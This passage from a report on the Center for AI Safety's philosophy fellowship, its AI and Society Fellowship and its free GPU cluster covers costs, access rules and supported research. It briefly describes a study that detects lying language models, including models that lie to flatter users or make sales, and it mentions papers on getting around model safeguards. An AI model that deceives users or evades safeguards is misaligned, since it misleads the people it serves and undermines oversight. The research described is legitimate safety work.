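Researchers can't always remove one piece of information cleanly, which complicates this approach. Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma showed in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that removal methods based on probes can leave some of the target information in place and destroy other information that the network needs. A drop in performance may then come from losing that other information. This is a problem with the available tools more than with Harding's definition, but it limits how confidently anyone can apply it.

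CAIS says the paper was published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in October 2023, but that may be when the journal accepted it. The paper fits the fellowship's stated plan more closely than the other three do, because it takes a loosely used concept and gives experimenters a way to test it.

### Counting the papers and other results

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) counted 18 original papers from the fellowship around October 2023. Its dated log of fellowship news names 13: nine drafts and four papers that journals had accepted or published. CAIS raised its count to 21 at the end of the year (Center for AI Safety, 2023) and to more than 25 by 2026. The rise is plausible, since philosophy papers often take years to finish and publish, but CAIS doesn't appear to have issued a full list, so outsiders can't check which papers it included.

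Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. They set a deadline of 1 November 2023 and received more than 30 submissions. That number is better evidence of wider interest among philosophers than the fellows' own output. Gallow's and Thornley's papers seem to have appeared in the issue. Publication there is a less independent test of the fellows' work than publication elsewhere, because Kirk-Giannini was a fellow and Hendrycks directed CAIS.

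The fellows also started three workshops at leading philosophy conferences and received $50,000 for a workshop to bring together technical and conceptual researchers. Sharadin organised another workshop, on tests for measuring AI systems, planned for March 2024 at the University of Hong Kong. He argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that researchers shouldn't publicly release most AI research, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini wrote in the *Boston Globe* that both present and future harms from AI are worrying. CAIS said in 2023 that fellows had begun two books. In its 2026 announcement, CAIS mentioned one, due from Oxford University Press, but didn't name its title or authors.

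### Where the fellows went

At least five fellows kept working on AI. Thornley moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he continues to work on the shutdown problem. Goldstein joined the University of Hong Kong, and Lawfare's *Simon Goldstein* lists AI safety among his research subjects. Long co-founded an organisation to evaluate AI systems for consciousness, sentience and agency, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Robert Long*. Anghami's podcast listing *We're Not Ready for AI Consciousness* identifies him as the founder of Eleos AI.

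Harding stayed at Stanford and Kirk-Giannini at Rutgers, and they kept working together. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) def2nds a broad definition of the field, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They objected to defining the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, or as a branch of safety engineering. Hendrycks's course had drawn heavily on safety engineering, so the two former fellows were questioning an idea that CAIS had helped to spread.

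Three others became affiliates of the MINT Lab, a research group on the philosophy of AI led by Seth Lazar, where Harding is also an affiliate. MINT Lab's *William D’Alessandro* lists D'Alessandro at Oxford and describes his interest in how AI could transform society. Laskowski has turned to responsibility for creating artificial beings, according to MINT Lab's *Nick Laskowski*, and Gallow is interested in AI and rational choice, according to MINT Lab's *J. Dimitri Gallow*.

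The University of Hong Kong lists Sharadin's research on AI, and its AI&Humanity Lab lists Hong as a postdoctoral fellow, but both biographies date from around the time of the fellowship. It is unclear whether Barrington and Lloyd continued in the field.

It is harder to judge how many of the fellows would have worked on AI anyway. Long had been a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks from AI, before joining CAIS. Seven paid months probably made more difference to a philosopher who had not worked on AI before.

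### The AI and Society Fellowship

CAIS returned to the idea in 2026 with scholars from other disciplines. The AI and Society Fellowship ran in San Francisco from 1 June to 21 August and was open to economists, lawyers, international relations scholars and people in related fields. Fellows would study questions such as who gains wealth and power from AI, how the public can hold developers to account, and how states compete over the technology. Applicants needed a record of good research but did not need to have worked on AI before.

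The Center for AI Safety's 2026 AI and Society Fellowship offered $25,000, travel to San Francisco, and lunch and dinner at the office. The $25,000 works out to roughly $2,100 a week, compared with about $2,000 for the philosophy fellows. But the philosophy fellows also received a housing stipend, while the 2026 fellows normally had to pay for their own housing, so the 2026 terms were probably less generous overall.

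The new fellowship was also less than half as long, and CAIS put more weight on quick results. It preferred projects that could produce something within three to six months because it thought early work could have an outsized influence on a young field. CAIS had steeply discounted later research in its cost-effectiveness model for similar reasons. Fellows could choose their own projects, which could lead to an article, a blog post or a series of lectures. They would present their work to each other and to outside academics at a closing workshop.

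CAIS described the philosophers' programme as similar in size, which suggests a cohort of about a dozen. The University of Georgia School of Law's *Turner, Christian* names one member, an associate professor of law who planned to research AI governance. The rest of the cohort, the organisers and any finished research are not publicly documented.

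## The free compute cluster

CAIS's compute cluster served researchers who had experiments in mind but lacked the machines to run them. Large AI models run on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once, and a single experiment can need several. Cost was one obstacle, but many universities also lacked the space, power and specialist staff for a large cluster, according to *Center for AI Safety*, a case study by WEKA, which supplies the cluster's storage software. Steven Basart of CAIS argued in the case study that sharing one cluster would be better than having each researcher spend millions on equipment.

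### What the hardware allows

The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* describes 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory, and 1,600-gigabit-per-second links between machines. CAIS rents the machines from Oracle's cloud service, which puts eight A100s in each, so the cluster has 32 machines.

Memory is often the first obstacle for a researcher with a large model. Consider one with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That was the size of the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023 for anyone to download. In the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes:

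70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

The model is too big for one A100 but fits on two, with 20 GB left over for the text it is processing.

Full fine-tuning, or further training all of an existing model's parameters, takes far more memory. With Adam, a very common training method, each parameter typically needs about 16 bytes: two for the parameter itself, two for the gradient that shows how to correct it, four for a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight for two running averages of past gradients.

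70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 GB

That fills 14 A100s before the training examples take up any memory. Two of Oracle's machines have 1,280 GB together, so the job could barely fit on them with short examples, and the full cluster could run 16 such jobs at once. Researchers can save a lot of memory by training only a small set of added parameters, but then they are studying a different kind of training.

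Machines that share a training job have to exchange gradients at every step, so the speed of the links between them matters. At full speed, CAIS's links would move 140 GB in 0.7 seconds. An ordinary 10-gigabit connection would take almost two minutes, and a training run can have thousands of steps.

Over a year, the cluster offers:

256 GPUs × 24 hours × 365 days = 2,242,560 GPU-hours

The programme cost about $2.8 million in 2023, according to CAIS's tax filing, which Impala reproduces. If all 256 GPUs were available from the start of February, when the cluster opened, CAIS paid an estimated $1.36 per GPU-hour, and a full year at that rate would cost about $3.1 million. The GPUs themselves would have cost less if the $2.8 million includes staff and storage, and each GPU-hour would have cost more if the cluster started with fewer GPUs.

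The cluster supported 63 research projects, according to the same filing. An equal share would have been about four GPUs running all year, at a cost of $44,000 per project. Actual shares probably varied widely, because some researchers ran many small simulations on one GPU each while others needed large groups of GPUs for language models.

### Who built and ran it

Basart is the only person public sources connect with running the cluster. The Org's *Steven Basart* lists Basart as manager of research and development from May 2022, a month after CAIS was founded, with a PhD in computer science from the University of Chicago and an earlier job on SpaceX's satellite programmes. MATS's *Steven Basart* describes Basart as a research and reliability engineer who works on infrastructure for AI safety projects. Basart spoke for CAIS about the cluster's design problems and costs, so was almost certainly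 one of the people in charge of it, though this doesn't establish that Basart designed it or ran it alone.

CAIS has said that a dedicated team supports the users, but the other engineers are not publicly documented. In July 2025 it was hiring an engineer for the team to maintain the cluster with the cloud provider and help users with technical problems (Center for AI Safety, *DevOps Engineer*, 2025). The engineer would also track how much computing people used, prepare billing reports and build websites for CAIS's research projects. CAIS offered $100,000 to $140,000 a year and named Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Cambridge and Harvard among the universities whose researchers used the cluster.

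Sharing the machines caused problems that a single laboratory might have avoided. A program called SLURM queued users' jobs and assigned them GPUs, but at first nothing limited how much data people stored. One user unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes during training, and several groups kept separate copies of the same datasets. Oracle's storage service was also slow at looking up the millions of small files that training uses, which delayed experiments.

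CAIS responded by setting storage quotas and installing WEKA's software, which combined the mostly unused drives inside the GPU machines into one shared store. According to WEKA, this cut storage costs by 90 per cent and made storage five times faster. WEKA's *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* also reports a sixfold rise in the number of researchers over 18 months. WEKA was advertising its product, and the sixfold figure is doubtful because the longer case study compares an average of 30 people using the cluster "at any given time" with a later figure of more than 200, which is close to CAIS's count of everyone it had given an account.

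### Schmidt Sciences and the narrowing of access

CAIS designed the cluster for ML safety research. CAIS pointed applicants to the topics in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and Hendrycks's course, and considered other topics if applicants could explain how the research would improve safety. At first anyone could apply through a form, but CAIS meant it mainly for professors because capacity was limited. CAIS later stopped taking applications through the form.

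By September 2025, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) accepted new outside applications to use the cluster only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The rule covered new applications, so earlier users may have kept their access. CAIS's own staff could use the cluster too. *CAIS Job Opening* describes training and testing models on it as part of a research engineer's work.

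The arrangement with Schmidt Sciences dates back to at least February 2025. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects and offered them computing power from CAIS and access to OpenAI's models. Two of the grants went to Daniel Kang and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety Science Program*. Kang planned to measure how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks, and Li planned to build a virtual environment for testing AI systems automatically. Li had already co-written one of the best-known papers that used the cluster.

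It is unclear whether Schmidt Sciences buys computing from CAIS for its grantees or CAIS donates the computing and lets Schmidt Sciences choose who gets it. Schmidt Sciences cannot have paid for the cluster's opening in 2023, because the Schmidts founded the organization in 2024. That money probably came from CAIS's general funds, and Good Ventures' grants to CAIS in 2023 could easily have covered the cost.

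Under the new rule, CAIS no longer had to judge applications, because Schmidt Sciences had already assessed the projects. But the rule also limited free computing to researchers who already had substantial funding, since the 27 projects shared $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each. A doctoral student with a good idea and no grant, who might have gained the most, could no longer apply alone.

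Later grantees may not depend on CAIS at all. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, for a Schmidt Sciences programme on detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models, offers access to Schmidt Sciences' own computing resources. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers computing resources alongside grants that can exceed $5 million.

The cluster may have shrunk. CAIS's page still listed 256 GPUs in September 2025, but a 2026 copy lists 80, and the reason is not publicly documented. Eighty GPUs would amount to ten of Oracle's machines and provide about 700,000 GPU-hours a year. They could run five full fine-tuning jobs of the size described above at once, down from 16. CAIS still featured the cluster on its home page in November 2026.

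### Users and papers

| Date | Users | Papers in total | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About 200 | 32 | Not given |
| End of 2024 | About 350 | 109 | Over 4,000 |
| Later, undated | Not given | Not given | Over 16,000 |

The 2023 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's review of that year. The next row comes from Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), which counts 77 new papers in 2024. The totals are consistent, since 32 plus 77 is 109. The 2023 tax filing gives 36 papers, not 32, possibly because it includes papers still under review or covers the last weeks of the year. The largest citation figure comes from a job advertisement, Center for AI Safety's *Member of Program Staff*.

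Three papers from 2023 give an idea of the research. In *The Reversal Curse*, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. They trained models on invented facts, such as the name of a composer followed by the title of a work. Given the title and asked for the composer, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. In a test with real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

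One explanation is that these models learn to predict the next word from the words before it. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but doesn't directly make A more likely after B. The failure occurs with facts learned in training, but a model can usually reverse a sentence that is in the question itself. In safety testing, a model's failure to answer one question therefore doesn't show that it lacks the underlying fact.

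*DecodingTrust*, by Boxin Wang and colleagues including Li, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for problems such as toxic language, stereotypes, leaks of private information and unfair decisions. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but it was more easily misled by deliberately deceptive instructions, perhaps because it followed instructions more precisely. The paper won an outstanding paper award at the NeurIPS conference.

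In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector. They counted a false answer as a lie only if they could show that the model knew the truth, a distinction similar to the one between honesty and truthfulness in Hendrycks's course. After a suspected lie, they asked the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and used a simple statistical model to predict from the answers whether the AI had lied. They trained the detector on GPT-3.5, which they had told to lie about factual questions. It also worked on other language models, and on models that lied to flatter a user or make a sale. But the researchers had mostly instructed or trained the models to lie, so the results don't show that the detector would catch a capable model that lied for its own reasons and knew about the test.

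Other researchers used the cluster to detect Android malware, find security flaws in source code and measure whether AI agents behave ethically in text-based games. Several papers covered ways to get around language models' safeguards.

### How much the cluster added

CAIS credits the cluster with "supporting" these papers, which could mean anything from a few hours on one GPU to months on dozens. The three papers above all relied heavily on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI ran on its own servers and did not release for download, so CAIS's cluster could only have handled other parts of the work, such as experiments on Llama models. Those parts may have been essential, since they showed whether a result held beyond one company's models, but the cluster did not produce the papers' best-known findings by itself.

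Some of the cluster's papers are also CAIS's own. Its page lists 53 papers, about half the total at the end of 2024, and eight of them name Hendrycks as an author. Joshua Clymer, a former CAIS project manager, is the first author of another, and CAIS presented a tenth as its own research. These ten make up 19 per cent of the list, so most of the listed papers came from outside groups, as CAIS intended. But in its review of 2023, CAIS listed four of the papers as highlights of its own research and also counted the cluster's papers as field-building, so adding the two kinds of work together would count some papers twice.

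The citation totals are even weaker evidence about safety. The 4,000 citations at the end of 2024 average 37 per paper, but citations are usually concentrated in a few popular papers. Older papers also keep getting cited, so a rise to 16,000 doesn't require any new research. Researchers cite a paper on attacks whether they want to prevent the attacks or improve them.

CAIS's best evidence that the cluster made a difference is a 2023 user survey. Of the laboratories that answered, 70 per cent said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30 per cent said it significantly sped up their research. CAIS did not give the number of responses, so the margin of error is unknown. If seven of ten laboratories chose the first answer, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 35 to 93 per cent. If 35 of 50 did, it would run from about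 55 to 82 per cent. In its tax filing, CAIS gives the same percentages for "researchers", so it is unclear whether the survey counted laboratories or individuals.

More respondents would not fix the other problems. Those who answered were getting free compute and had reason to praise it, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. Work described as "impossible at its current scope" might also have reached the same conclusion with a smaller experiment. The answers are still plausible for work on large models, which need a lot of memory, and free access very likely made some difference. But nobody can use the 70 per cent figure to work out how many of the 109 papers would not exist without CAIS.

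Some universities now have comparable hardware. UAlbany's *AI Supercomputer Access Request* offers researchers at the University at Albany, a public university in New York, time on 24 machines with eight A100 GPUs each, or 192 in total. That is three quarters of the CAIS cluster at its full size and more than twice the 80 GPUs in the 2026 figure. Unlike the CAIS cluster, which was reserved for safety research at many universities, Albany's machines serve every subject at a single university.

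The shortage persists elsewhere. Harvard University's *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Awards request for proposals* describes computing on the scale of the institute's cluster as otherwise unavailable to faculty and usually too expensive to rent. A free cluster could therefore still help a safety researcher a lot in 2026, but it would help much less if the researcher's university already had hundreds of GPUs.
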